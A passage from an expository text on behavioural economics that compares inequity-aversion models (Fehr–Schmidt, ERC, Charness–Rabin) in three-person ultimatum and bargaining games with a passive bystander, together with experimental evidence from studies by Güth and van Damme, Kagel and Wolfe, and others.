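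In ERC, a dollar for Z matters to A only because it raises the total and so lowers A's share. A likes this if A's share is above a third and dislikes it if it is below a third. A dollar for B has the same effect. An ERC proposer who keeps $4 of a fixed $10 is therefore just as happy when B gets $6 and Z gets nothing as when they get $3 each.

Fehr and Schmidt object to this feature of ERC in another setting. Suppose everyone pays into a common fund except one defector. The contributors then have less than the average, and under ERC any of them can improve their relative position by punishing anyone. They have no reason to punish the defector rather than another contributor, although people in experiments clearly target the defector.

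The Fehr–Schmidt formula does better there, but it also makes most proposers indifferent to how the others divide what is left. If A is ahead of both B and Z in dividing a sum $c$, A's utility is

$$U_A = x_A - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(2x_A - x_B - x_Z\right) = x_A - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(3x_A - c\right).$$

The payoffs of B and Z appear only as a sum unless one of them gets more than A, the proposer. So if A keeps $6 of $10, A doesn't care whether B and Z get $2 each or B gets $4 and Z gets nothing.

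The same equation shows when A wants to give any money away. Keeping another dollar raises A's utility by $1 - 1.5\beta$, so A prefers to keep as much as possible if $\beta$ is below 2/3 and to split the money evenly three ways if it is above. The cutoff is $(n-1)/n$ with $n$ players, and was 0.5 in the two-player dictator game, so a person who would split evenly with one other player may give nothing when there are two.

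A Charness–Rabin proposer cares how B and Z divide the remainder, because moving money to the poorer of them raises the lowest payoff. If the proposer could dictate the division, they would give money away only if $\kappa$ is above $2/(2+\delta)$, and would then treat B and Z equally.

### What the responder's veto does for the bystander

Now let B be a responder whose rejection leaves all three with nothing. Consider an offer in which nobody gets more than B. The worst case for a B who dislikes being ahead is that A and Z get nothing, so accepting is worth at least

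$$x_B - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(x_B + x_B\right) = (1-\beta)x_B.$$

This is positive whenever $\beta$ is below 1, so B accepts. More generally, a Fehr–Schmidt responder never turns down money only because others get less. Fehr and Schmidt use the same reasoning in their proof about competing proposers, where a responder accepts any offer of at least half even though the losing proposers get nothing.

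Z's low payoff can still change the decision of a responder who gets more than Z but less than the proposer. Suppose A would get $8, B $2 and Z nothing. Accepting is worth $2 - 3\alpha - \beta$ to B, so if B's $\alpha$ is 0.6, B accepts when $\beta$ is 0 and rejects when $\beta$ is 0.5.

But the same responder would reject $2 out of $10 in the ordinary two-player game, whatever their $\beta$. Adding Z halves the weight on the gap between B and A, because the formula averages over the other players. When Z gets nothing, B accepts any share of at least

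$$s' = \frac{\alpha}{2 + 2\alpha - \beta}.$$

A responder with an $\alpha$ of 0.75 and a $\beta$ of 0.5 requires 25 percent when there is a bystander who receives nothing, compared with 30 percent when there are only two players. The proposer can therefore keep $7.50 of $10 instead of $7.

A gift to Z lowers the least that B will accept, but it costs the proposer more than it saves whenever B's $\beta$ is below 1. In this example, giving Z $1 lowers B's minimum from $2.50 to about $2.08, which saves the proposer about 42 cents. A proposer whose own $\beta$ is below 2/3 therefore gives Z nothing.

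ERC responders also become easier to satisfy, because their ideal share falls from a half to a third. To get a number, one can use an example function from Ockenfels and Bolton, which for three players is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{b}{2}\left(\sigma_i - \frac13\right)^2.$$

A responder with $b = 44.4$, who required $2 out of $10 with one other player, now requires only about $1.10.

The predictions change again if Z's payoff depends on whether B rejects. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) extended both models to a three-person ultimatum game in which chance decides which of the other two players responds. Suppose Z receives $3 if B rejects. Under Fehr–Schmidt, rejecting is now worth $-1.5\alpha$ instead of 0, because B would be behind Z. Under ERC, rejecting now leaves B with a share of zero, where it would otherwise count as one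 third, so B accepts any positive offer, even if Z's payment is only a cent. Both models predict that paying the bystander on rejection makes responders more willing to accept, out of something like envy. If Z instead loses $3, a Fehr–Schmidt responder also becomes more willing to accept, but because they dislike being ahead of Z.

### The ERC analysis of a game with an inactive player

*Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1993) reports an ultimatum game in which the proposer divides a sum among themselves, a responder and an inactive third player. The responder gets a message about the proposal and accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, all three get nothing. *Strategy and Equity* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 1998) analyses this game using ERC.

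If B is an ERC responder who knows the size of the sum and the amount offered to B, learning how A and Z would divide the rest should make no difference to B's decision. If a message revealed only Z's amount, B would be uncertain about B's own payoff and share.

Once A, the proposer, has decided how much to keep, A gains nothing by giving a dollar to Z instead of B, but a dollar for B makes a rejection less likely if B's share is low. A therefore offers B enough to make acceptance likely and gives Z as little as the rules allow. This is true even if A cares a great deal about fairness in the ERC sense, because A still gets exactly the ideal share when A receives a third, B two thirds and Z nothing.

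ERC fits the experimental results well, but those results are weak evidence that people have the particular motives it assumes. A selfish proposer who fears rejection would also pay B and neglect Z, as would a Fehr–Schmidt proposer with a $\beta$ below 2/3. The results conflict with the Fehr–Schmidt model only if one assumes strong inequity aversion.

In their part of *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), Bolton and Ockenfels call fair choice "asymmetrically self-centered", meaning that people sacrifice more to get fairness for themselves than to help others. The people most likely to fight an unfair division are those whose own relative standing would suffer most from it. A bystander often suffers most but has no way to fight the division.

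In his part of the retrospective, van Damme is less satisfied with such models. His work with Güth on the three-person game convinced him that behaviour depends heavily on context. He doubts that a formula based only on outcomes explains people's choices, even when it fits them.

### A deal that takes the bystander's money

So far, the worst outcome for Z was getting nothing. Now suppose A, B and Z each start with $10. A deal would give A and B $4 each and cost Z $10.

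| | A | B | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Deal | 14 | 14 | 0 | 28 |

Without the deal there are no gaps, so a Fehr–Schmidt bargainer has a utility of 10. With the deal, A is level with B but $14 ahead of Z, which gives

$$14 - \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot 14 = 14 - 7\beta.$$

A accepts if this is more than 10, which happens when $\beta$ is below 4/7, or about 0.57. B's calculation is the same. $\alpha$ doesn't affect the result, because neither bargainer has less than anyone else.

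In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 60 percent of people would accept, and the 40 percent with a $\beta$ of 0.6 would refuse. Both bargainers have to agree, so the deal would go through in 36 percent of randomly matched pairs. Z benefits here because either bargainer can refuse.

For a Charness–Rabin bargainer, the deal raises their own payoff by 4, lowers the smallest payoff by 10 and lowers the total by 2. The change in utility is

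$$4(1-\kappa) - \kappa\left[10\delta + 2(1-\delta)\right] = 4 - \kappa(6 + 8\delta).$$

The bargainer refuses if $\kappa$ is above $4/(6+8\delta)$. This threshold is 2/3 if they care only about the total ($\delta = 0$) and 2/7 if they care only about the worst-off ($\delta = 1$).

In ERC, the deal increases A's payoff from $10 to $14 and A's share from a third to a half. A refuses if the penalty for having too large a share outweighs the extra $4. With the example function, the penalty is $b/72$, so A refuses only if $b$ is above 288. With the $b$ of 44.4 from the earlier examples, the penalty is just 0.62, so A would accept. A also doesn't care who bears the loss, because A would still have $14 out of $28 if B and Z ended up with $7 each.

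### How much harm the bargainers accept

The Fehr–Schmidt result generalises easily. Suppose all three start with the same amount, and a deal gives each bargainer $g$ and costs Z $h$. Each bargainer ends up $g + h$ ahead of Z, so they accept if $g$ is greater than $\frac{\beta}{2}(g+h)$. Rearranging gives

$$h < \frac{g(2-\beta)}{\beta}.$$

The deal lowers the total if $h$ is above $2g$. The table shows the largest harm a bargainer will accept for each dollar they gain.

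| β | Largest harm to Z per dollar of A's gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | $7.00 |
| 0.38 | $4.26 |
| 0.50 | $3.00 |
| 0.60 | $2.33 |
| 0.67 | $2.00 |
| 0.80 | $1.50 |

The bargainers refuse every deal that lowers the total only if $\beta$ is at least 2/3, which is higher than the value for any type in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population. If $\beta$ is above 2/3, they also refuse some deals that would raise the total. With a $\beta$ of 0.8, for example, they turn down a deal that gives them $10 each and costs Z $16.

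For Charness–Rabin bargainers, the corresponding limit is

$$h < \frac{g(1+\kappa-2\kappa\delta)}{\kappa},$$

and they refuse every deal that lowers the total if $\kappa$ is at least $1/(1+2\delta)$. If they care equally about the total and the worst-off, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 is enough. If they care only about the total, $\kappa$ has to be 1, because with any lower value they still give their own gain extra weight.

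Starting wealth cancels out in the Fehr–Schmidt model if everyone starts with the same amount, but not in ERC. If everyone in the example had started with $100, A's share would have risen only from 33.3 to 34.9 percent, and A would refuse only with a $b$ above about 32,000. Unequal starting wealth also changes the Fehr–Schmidt result. If Z starts with $20 and the bargainers start with $10 each, the same deal leaves the bargainers with $14 each and Z with $10. The bargainers accept for any permitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because they gain money and nobody is ahead of them any more.

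The number of bystanders matters even more, because the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the gaps. Suppose A and B gain $4 each while each of 100 bystanders loses $4, much as when two firms overcharge many customers. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, accepting changes A's utility by

$$4 - \frac{0.5}{101}\cdot 100\cdot 8 \approx 0.04,$$

so A just accepts a deal that brings the bargainers $8 and costs everyone else $400. With only one bystander, a bargainer with this $\beta$ would have refused to take more than $12 for the same gain. A Charness–Rabin bargainer adds up the losses instead of averaging them, and with $\delta = 0.5$ refuses if $\kappa$ is above 0.02.

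### When only one bargainer cares

A single bargainer with a high $\beta$ can stop a harmful deal by refusing it. Persuading the bargainers to share their gains with Z is harder. Suppose A and B have $5 each, Z has nothing, and B considers giving Z $1. B loses the dollar, falls $1 behind A, and closes the gap with Z by $2. Under Fehr–Schmidt, B's utility changes by

$$-1 - \frac{\alpha}{2} + \beta,$$

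which is negative for every $\beta$ below 1. B will not give alone, however much B dislikes being ahead. But if A and B each give 50 cents, neither falls behind the other, and a bargainer with a $\beta$ above 2/3 is in favour.

An ERC bargainer does not have this problem, because A's payoff matters to B only as part of the total. With the example function, B prefers giving the dollar to keeping it if $b$ is above about 86, whether or not A gives anything. The two models therefore make different predictions about how much a generous bargainer will give up when the other is selfish. *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) studies this situation by examining how people with different levels of concern bargain over a third person's share.

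### Majority votes and people left out of the winning group

A group that decides by majority can also leave people out, since the others can pass a division without them. Those left out are not quite bystanders, because each of them has a vote and might have made the proposal. Montero (2007), in *Inequity Aversion May Increase Inequity*, showed that inequity aversion can make the outcome less equal.

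Montero's model has $n$ identical players who divide a budget of 1. A proposal needs $q$ votes to pass, where $q$ is more than half of the players but not all. A proposer is drawn at random, and the others vote one after another. If the proposal fails, the draw is repeated with every player equally likely. All players have the same Fehr–Schmidt preferences and know this. Because $\beta$ is below $(n-1)/n$, nobody wants to give money away. In the main version, delay does not reduce payoffs. Montero looks for equilibria in which players respond only to the current proposal and treat the others symmetrically.

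In such an equilibrium, the proposer buys exactly $q-1$ votes and gives the remaining players nothing. Each partner gets just enough to make them indifferent between accepting and rejecting, which is a share of

$$y = \frac{\alpha + (n-1)(1-\beta)}{\alpha q(n-q+1) + n(n-1) - \beta\left(n^2 - nq + q(q-1)\right)}.$$

This falls as $\alpha$ or $\beta$ rises. Montero gives an example with five players and three votes needed.

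| α | β | Proposer | Each of two partners | Each of two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 64% | 18% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 71% | 15% | 0 |
| very large | 0 | 78% | 11% | 0 |

A partner who rejects in effect enters a lottery, with a one-third chance of becoming the proposer and a two-thirds chance of getting nothing. Players with a higher $\alpha$ dislike the partner's small share, but they dislike even more getting nothing while others divide everything. A higher $\beta$ makes winning the lottery less attractive, because a proposer ends up far ahead of everyone. Both effects make partners settle for less. In an ordinary ultimatum game, by contrast, rejecting guarantees that both players get nothing and so are equal.

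Montero derives a similar result for ERC and for a version in which the penalty for being behind grows with the square of the gap, so the result does not depend entirely on the linear formula. However, if the players are impatient and discount the next round heavily enough, rejecting an offer again resembles doing so in the ultimatum game, and more inequity-averse partners get larger shares. With three players, a discount factor of 0.5, an $\alpha$ of 7 and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the partner gets about 37 percent and the third player still gets nothing.

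Experiments on this voting game had not shown the effect when Montero wrote. Fréchette and colleagues found that people rejected very small offers and divided the money more equally than theory predicts for selfish players. Montero suggests that the players may have followed rules of thumb or wanted to punish unkind proposers. She also describes an experiment by Okada and Riedl in which a rejection ended the game, so nobody risked being left out of a later deal. The proposer could make a deal with one or both of the other players, and including both raised the total but lowered the amount per person. The results matched both inequity-aversion models' prediction that two players would make a deal without the third.

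A later experiment casts more doubt on the assumption that everyone is inequity-averse. *Why should majority voting be unfair?* (2017) compared a one-round version of the voting game with one that could continue indefinitely, to separate altruism from inequity aversion. It classified only around 10 percent of subjects as inequity-averse and most of the rest as altruists whose concern for others depends on how well off they themselves are.

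## Measuring what bargainers give to a passive third player

A proposer who gives a bystander $1 out of $10 may care about the bystander, or may expect the responder to reject an offer that leaves the bystander with nothing. Güth and van Damme separated these motives by varying how much of the offer the responder could see.

### Changing what the responder sees

The proposer in their experiment divided 120 points, worth 12 Dutch guilders, among the three players. Each share had to be a multiple of 5 and at least 5, so the bystander always got something if the responder accepted. The responder saw the whole division, only the responder's share, or only the bystander's share, and all the players knew in advance which of these it would be.

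A proposer who only wants a fair division should choose the same one whatever the message contains. A selfish proposer who fears rejection should be generous only with shares the responder can see. If the responder sees only their own share, the bystander's payment can't influence the decision, so giving the bystander more than the compulsory 5 points suggests concern for the bystander. Likewise, the message that shows only the bystander's share can be used to test whether proposers care about the responder.

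When the responder sees all three shares, a gift to the bystander may be strategic even if the proposer doesn't expect the responder to sympathize with the bystander. The responder may mind only how much the proposer keeps, and if the responder's share is fixed, each point given to the bystander reduces that amount by a point.

Güth and van Damme recruited 216 students at Tilburg University, most of them in economics. Half played nine rounds that rotated through the three messages (the cycle mode), and the other half played six rounds with the same message every time (the constant mode). Players kept their roles but met new partners each round, and everyone learned the full division afterward. The bystanders had no decisions to make, so the experimenters asked them to help check the other players' earnings.

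The table gives the typical shares in points. The figures come from the 1993 draft of the paper and may differ in detail from those in the article published in 1998.

| Responder sees | Responder's share | Bystander's share | Rejections in cycle mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole division | about 40 in later rounds | about 10 in later rounds | 1 of 108 |
| Own share only | about 40 | close to 5 in the last rounds | 3 of 108 |
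| Bystander's share only | less than the bystander's | more than the responder's | 18 of 108 |

When the responder saw only their own share, the bystander received little more than the minimum, or about 4 percent of the total, compared with the 10 to 25 percent that recipients get in ordinary dictator games. This suggests that proposers give a powerless player less when they also have to satisfy a responder. But the comparison is rough, because the Tilburg students played repeatedly and proposers kept more as they gained experience.

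Showing the responder the whole division raised the bystander's share from about 5 points to about 10, but the responder still got about four times as much as the bystander.

The bystander did better than the responder only when the responder couldn't see their own share. In this condition, the responder's average share started at 11.7 points in the cycle mode and 17.5 in the constant mode, and it tended to fall with experience. Having a veto apparently helps responders little when they don't know what they are being offered. Proposers were also no more generous to the responder than to the bystander here, which makes it hard to argue that they had a general taste for fairness and just overlooked the bystander.

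Güth and van Damme conclude that proposers have no intrinsic interest in fair results, though they acknowledge exceptions. The conclusion seems too strong as a claim about every proposer, because gifts to the bystander varied widely when only those gifts were visible. But the averages are what one would expect if most proposers were selfish and feared rejection. ERC also predicts that proposers will neglect the bystander.

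Responders rejected 39 of the 540 offers across both modes, or about 7 percent. In the cycle mode, most rejections came when responders saw only the bystander's share. They seem to have treated that number as a clue to their own payment. A very low share suggested a greedy proposer, and a share between 20 and 40 could look like the proposer was only pretending to be generous. Past experience also mattered in the cycle mode, where a previous share of less than 15 points when only the bystander's share was shown could explain 10 of the 11 rejections for which this explanation was possible.

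No experienced responder rejected an offer purely because the bystander got too little. This is weaker evidence of indifference than it appears, because a rejection would have taken away even the 5 or 10 points the offer gave the bystander. A responder who cared about the bystander's income, rather than about punishing the proposer, had a good reason to accept.

The cycle mode also made proposers react more strongly to the messages. They kept less than constant-mode proposers when the responder saw everything or only their own share, and more when the responder saw only the bystander's share. This may be because experiencing all three messages helped people understand how they differed. Güth and van Damme had considered that cycle-mode proposers might find it easier to exploit the bystander, since they could tell themselves that the bystander would do better under another message. But constant-mode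 proposers, who had no such excuse, kept more when responders saw only their own share.

### Testing other populations

Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2007), in *Bargaining outside the lab*, ran a three-person bargaining experiment with 5,132 readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit*. The readers made similar decisions to students in the laboratory, which makes it less likely that the laboratory results are peculiar to the setting, for example because economics students are unusually selfish. Older participants and women cared more about equal distributions. Those who took part online were more self-regarding than those who used mail or fax, but readers chose the medium themselves, so the internet didn't necessarily make them more selfish. *Will you accept without knowing what* reports that rejection rates rose with age in other newspaper experiments.

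Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2007), in *Interregional diversity of fairness concerns*, studied whether distance between the players matters. In one treatment, all 27 students were in Jena. In the other, 108 students in Berlin, Bonn and Jena played in groups with one person from each town, and everyone knew where the others were. The sum was either 80 or 120 points, each worth 20 US cents, and only the proposer knew which. The responder saw their own share and the bystander's, but not the proposer's.

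Every student chose a division for each sum from a fixed list, and said which of 16 possible offers they would accept as a responder. A random draw then assigned the roles of proposer, responder and bystander. On average, proposers gave bystanders 15 percent in Berlin, 19 percent in Bonn, and 19 to 20 percent in Jena. Responders got between 28 and 35 percent.

These bystanders did much better than those in Tilburg, who got about 8 percent even when the responder saw everything. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The German students played once, so they had no chance to learn how little they could give the bystander without having the offer rejected. They also made their decisions before knowing their own role, which may have encouraged them to imagine being the bystander. The list of divisions was also coarse. With 80 points, for example, a proposer who wanted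 to give the responder 20 had to give the bystander 0, 20 or 40. Because all of these differences were present at once, the comparison does not show which one mattered.

Proposers also had a financial reason to be generous. The table shows how often responders rejected some of the offers.

| Responder gets | Bystander gets | Berlin | Bonn | Jena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 47% | 53% | 32% |
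| 20 | 20 | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| 20 | 40 | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| 20 | 60 | 56% | 50% | 19% |
| 40 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| 40 | 20 | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| 40 | 40 | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 0 | 80 | 92% | 81% | 92% |

Suppose a proposer has 80 points and offers the responder 20. If the bystander gets nothing, the proposer keeps 60, but in Berlin 47 percent of responders reject, so the proposer earns about 32 points on average. If the bystander gets 20, the proposer keeps only 40, but 19 percent reject, so the average is again about 32. In Bonn, including the bystander earns the proposer more (36 points against 28), while in Jena it earns slightly less (38 against 41). The proposer can therefore give the bystander a quarter of the points with little or no loss in expected earnings.

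Goerg and colleagues conclude that responders show solidarity with the bystander, because they are significantly more likely to reject an offer that gives the bystander nothing. But such an offer also leaves the proposer with more money. A responder who disliked only the proposer's greed would reject it too, so the design cannot be used to separate that motive from solidarity.

The rows where the responder gets 20 offer evidence without this problem. As the bystander's share rises from 20 to 60, the proposer keeps less, yet rejections increase, especially in Berlin and Bonn. Some responders may have resented getting less than someone with no power, but the pattern is only suggestive because Goerg and colleagues found no significant effect in their regression. In the last row, responders were offered zero and so lost nothing by rejecting. The great majority rejected, even though this took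 80 points from the bystander.

*Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game* (Goerg, Güth and colleagues, 2008) reports on 243 students. It appears to include the 135 from the earlier paper, so the two are not independent. The 108 new participants were in Germany, Israel and Palestine, again with one person from each place in every group. On average, German proposers gave bystanders 21 percent, Israeli proposers 16 percent and Palestinian proposers 23 percent.

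Across the whole sample, 32 percent of proposers split the 120 points equally, and 12 percent kept at least 100. With 80 points, where the list contained no equal split, 47 percent kept 40 and gave 20 to each of the others. Goerg and colleagues also calculated that, given how responders actually decided, proposers in the all-German groups would have earned the most from 120 points by keeping 80 and giving 20 to each of the others. That offer gives the bystander 17 percent, which is close to the average gift, so proposers could have given that much without caring about bystanders.

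Students from Jena played in all three settings, and those who faced foreigners divided the money much as those who faced fellow students did. If proposers had left distant bystanders out of their reference group, one would expect them to give those bystanders less. But each setting had only 27 or 36 Jena students, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The acceptance data from the international groups are also hard to interpret, because Palestinian responders rejected even offers of 60 points or more between 33 and 64 percent of the time. Goerg and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that these students may not have believed the experiment was real.

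A bystander can also benefit from sharing the responder's interests. In an earlier game Tougareva helped develop, the third person shared with whoever accepted an offer, and players offered 20.3 percent more than in the typical two-person game. But the game also gave players different levels of need, so the third person may not fully explain the higher offers.

### Making generosity free

In all of these experiments, any point given to the bystander could have gone to someone else, so a proposer may care about the bystander but not enough to give up points. *Equity versus Efficiency* (Güth, Pull and colleagues, 2010) removed this trade-off with a "generosity game", in which the proposer's own payment is fixed and the proposer chooses only the total, from 12 to 22. One other player also gets a fixed payment, and the remaining player gets the rest. The two fixed payments add up to 12, so the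 remaining player gets between 0 and 10. The responder can still veto the deal.

The experimenters analysed the decisions of the 332 students, including 139 proposers, who answered all the control questions correctly. The remainder went to the bystander in half of the versions and to the responder in the other half. The proposer and the player who did not get the remainder received fixed payments of 9 and 3, 6 and 6, or 3 and 9, respectively.

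When both fixed payments were 6, bargainers most often chose a total of 18, which gave all three players 6. Hardly anyone chose 22, although this would have given the third player 4 more without reducing the others' payments. When the fixed payments were unequal, so that no total could make all three players equal, bargainers mostly chose the largest total. The third player could therefore receive more when the fixed payments were unequal than when they were equal.

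Neither Fehr–Schmidt nor the basic Charness–Rabin formula explains both results. If the bystander gets the remainder, a Fehr–Schmidt proposer who gets 6, like the responder, raises the bystander's payment to 6 and stops, because going further would put the proposer behind. This matches the popular choice of 18. But a Fehr–Schmidt proposer who gets 3 should stop when the bystander has 3, and the largest total gives the bystander 10. Charness–Rabin predicts the largest total in both cases, because raising the total never lowers anyone's payment. People seem to have valued equality mainly when they could achieve it completely.

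The responder's power also mattered when generosity cost proposers no money. Proposers whose own payment was fixed at 9 or 6 chose significantly larger totals when the extra money went to the responder than when it went to the bystander. The responder could reject the deal, so proposers had a reason to please them. When the fixed payment was 3, the totals did not differ significantly, perhaps because proposers who were already far behind did not want to fall further behind anyone.

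Most responders tolerated bad treatment of the bystander. Among those who accepted every total above their lowest acceptable one, 83 percent accepted even the smallest total when it left the bystander with nothing, compared with 36 percent when it left the responder with nothing. This comparison does not isolate concern for oneself from concern for others, because responders who rejected the smallest total gave up 3, 6 or 9 in the first case and nothing in the second.

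The bystanders in this experiment could refuse their own payment without affecting anybody else's. Fifteen of 49 said they would rather have nothing than accept an offer of 1. Inequity aversion cannot explain this, because refusing the money put them further behind the other players. The refusals look more like a protest.

*Three-Person Envy Games* (Bäker, Güth and colleagues, 2015) reversed the arrangement by fixing the other two players' payments, which again added up to 12. The proposer chose a total between 12 and 22 and kept what was left after those payments, so taking less helped nobody else. This measures how much people will pay for equality itself, separately from their willingness to give others money.

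The analysis included 266 students, of whom 109 were proposers. When the responder had a veto, 48 percent of proposers took the maximum of 10, compared with 70 percent when there was no veto. Fear of rejection explains part of their restraint. But even without a veto, 3 of 23 proposers took exactly 6 when the other players got 6 each. A linear Fehr–Schmidt proposer with $\beta$ below 1 would never do this, because it means giving up 4 units of the experiment's currency to be level with people who gain nothing from it.

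Proposers again cared more about complete equality than about partial equality. In the version with a veto, when the responder and the bystander each got 6, 30 percent of proposers gave up 4 to make everyone equal. When the responder got 9 and the bystander 3, 32 percent gave up 1 to match the responder. When the responder got 3 and the bystander 9, none gave up 7 to match the responder. In the version without a veto, no proposer gave up enough to match the poorer player either.

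The bystander's income was fixed in the envy game, but the bystander got nothing if the responder rejected. Responders who were due 9 rejected least often, and those who were due 3 rejected most often, apparently because they had less to lose. When the responder was due 3 and the bystander 9, between 7 and 37 percent of responders rejected, depending on the total. Some rejected even the smallest total, which gave the proposer nothing. A bystander was therefore more likely to be paid when the responder was well paid, even if the responder had no concern for the bystander.

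### Why a small gift is ambiguous

Suppose a proposer in Tilburg gives the responder 40 points and the bystander 5. The proposer may compare their own payoff with the bystander's but care too little about being ahead to give up points for equality. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, this happens if $\beta$ is below 2/3. Or the proposer may be strongly averse to inequality but have only the responder in their reference group. Both explanations predict the same small gift. We also can't tell whether the proposer wanted to give the bystander 5 points or nothing, because 5 was the minimum.

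Many proposers in the generosity game seem to have included the bystander in their idea of a fair division. The most popular total was 18 when it made all three players equal. A selfish proposer who left the bystander out of every comparison would have had no reason to prefer 18 to any other total that the responder would accept. This suggests that weak concern for the bystander is at least part of the reason for the small gifts in Tilburg. However, different students played the two games, and people may compare themselves with a bystander more readily when it costs them no money.

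A better test would measure each proposer's $\beta$ in a two-player game before introducing a bystander. If a proposer has a $\beta$ above 2/3 but still gives the bystander only the minimum when the responder cannot see that amount, the proposer probably has a narrow reference group rather than a weak dislike of being ahead.

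## Measuring whether responders weigh a third player when they reject

In Güth and van Damme's experiment, rejecting an offer always cost the bystander money. A sharper test keeps the offer the same and varies what the bystander gets if the responder rejects it. If responders care about the bystander's welfare, or about how their own payoff compares with the bystander's, their rejection rate should change with that amount.

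### Paying or charging the bystander

In Kagel and Wolfe's experiment, player X divided $15 among X, Y and Z, and had to offer Y and Z at least 10 cents each. Chance then picked Y or Z to respond. If the responder rejected, X and the responder got nothing, while the remaining player, the bystander, got a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. X did not know who would respond when making the offer, so X could not deliberately favor the responder at the bystander's expense. X offered Y and Z the same amount in 71 percent of cases.

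Suppose X offers (9, 3, 3), meaning $9 for X and $3 each for Y and Z, and Y is the responder. Accepting gives Y $3 and a fifth of the total. Under ERC, Y may still reject if there is no prize. With any prize, even $1, ERC predicts no rejections, because rejecting would leave Y with less cash and a share of zero.

The Fehr–Schmidt model allows some rejections. Accepting leaves Y $6 behind X and level with Z, which is worth $3 - 3\alpha$. If the prize is $c$, rejecting leaves Y level with X and $c$ behind Z, which is worth $-\alpha c/2$. Y therefore rejects if

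$$\alpha\left(3 - \frac{c}{2}\right) > 3.$$

This requires an $\alpha$ above 1 with no prize, above 1.2 with a $1 prize and above 2 with a $3 prize. With a prize of $6 or more, no value of $\alpha$ is high enough. Kagel and Wolfe chose $12 as the largest prize so that the model would predict that responders accept nearly every offer.

Responders rejected 21 percent of all offers with no prize, 15 percent with a $1 prize, 18 percent with $3 and 22 percent with $12. In the $12 session, the Fehr–Schmidt model ruled out rejection for 193 of the 200 offers, but responders rejected 39 of those 193.

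The overall rates are a little misleading because proposers happened to be more generous in the session without a prize, so the table groups the decisions by offer size.

| Offer to responder | No prize | $1 | $3 | $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2.25 | 18 of 22 rejected | 9 of 12 | 10 of 11 | 20 of 26 |
| $2.25 to $2.74 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 9 | 8 of 20 | none made |
| $2.75 to $4.24 | 19 of 55 | 5 of 26 | 14 of 100 | 23 of 115 |
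| $4.25 or more | 3 of 121 | 0 of 53 | 1 of 49 | 0 of 59 |

The prize made no clear difference to how often responders rejected very low offers. But they rejected 35 percent of offers between $2.75 and $4.24 without the prize and 17 percent with it. The prize may have deterred some responders with a moderate grievance from rejecting.

Kagel and Wolfe's regressions, which control for offer size, also hint at this. Having any prize made acceptance slightly more likely, but the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level and was weakest for the $12 prize, where both models predict it should be strongest. Each prize was tested in only one session, with 18 to 20 responders, so differences between the groups could explain a gap of this size. *Tests of Fairness Models Based on Equity Considerations* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2002), the published version, concludes that the prizes essentially did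 not reduce rejections.

Proposers don't seem to have expected one either. They kept similar amounts in all four sessions, although the $12 prize should have made low offers safe if responders were as averse to inequality as the models assume.

A responder who is angry with X may not mind that rejecting also helps Z. Kagel and Wolfe therefore ran another session in which a rejection cost the bystander $10. They gave everyone $15 at the start to cover this possibility, and deliberately described the $10 as a loss in the instructions. If Y rejects (9, 3, 3), Y ends up $10 ahead of Z and incurs a Fehr–Schmidt penalty of $5\beta$. With a $\beta$ of 0.38, Y should now reject only if $\alpha$ is above about 1.6, compared with 1 when rejecting leaves Z with nothing. A Charness–Rabin responder would also be reluctant, because rejecting makes the worst-off person much poorer.

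Responders rejected 14 percent of offers in this session, a slightly lower rate than before, but the difference was not significant once Kagel and Wolfe controlled for offer size. Only 21 people took part, 14 of them responders, so the session could easily have missed a moderate drop in rejections. The session does show that some people will take $10 from an uninvolved person to stop a proposer from profiting.

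### Swapping the people who get the money

Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, kept the amounts of money the same and changed who received them. Each of their 90 participants played six games five times, always in the same role. In three of the games, the proposer divided $10 with the responder, and the bystander got $0, $5 or $10 if the responder rejected the offer. In the other three, the proposer divided the $10 between the responder and the bystander, and the proposer got $0, $5 or $10 if the responder rejected.

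The table shows the outcomes when the proposer offers the responder $2 and the payment after a rejection is $10.

| Who is paid after a rejection | Decision | Proposer | Responder | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Accept | $8 | $2 | $0 |
| Bystander | Reject | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Proposer | Accept | $0 | $2 | $8 |
| Proposer | Reject | $10 | $0 | $0 |

In both games, a responder who accepts gets $2, and the other two players get $8 and $0. A responder who rejects gets nothing, and the other two get $10 and $0. Fehr–Schmidt, ERC and the basic Charness–Rabin formula depend on how much the other players get, but not on which of them gets it, so they predict the same decision in both games, whatever their parameter values.

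Bereby-Meyer and Niederle use this property to define a purely distributional model, in which swapping the other players' payoffs never changes what a person prefers. They also allow preferences to depend on every possible division in the game, which makes results that violate the model harder to explain away than earlier ones. For example, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had found that responders were much more likely to reject a split of $8 to $2 if the proposer could have offered $5 each than if the only alternative was $10 to $0. Nelson had found that capping offers at $4 in a $20 game made people more willing to accept $4. Responders seem to forgive a proposer who could not have offered more.

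But Bolton and Ockenfels could explain such results without appealing to intentions by changing the reference point in ERC. In this version, people regard the equal split as fair if it is available, and otherwise whichever outcome comes closest to it. A split of $8 to $2 is then fair when the only alternative is $10 to $0. This revision can't explain a difference within Bereby-Meyer and Niederle's pairs of games, because both games in a pair have the same possible divisions apart from who gets which amount.

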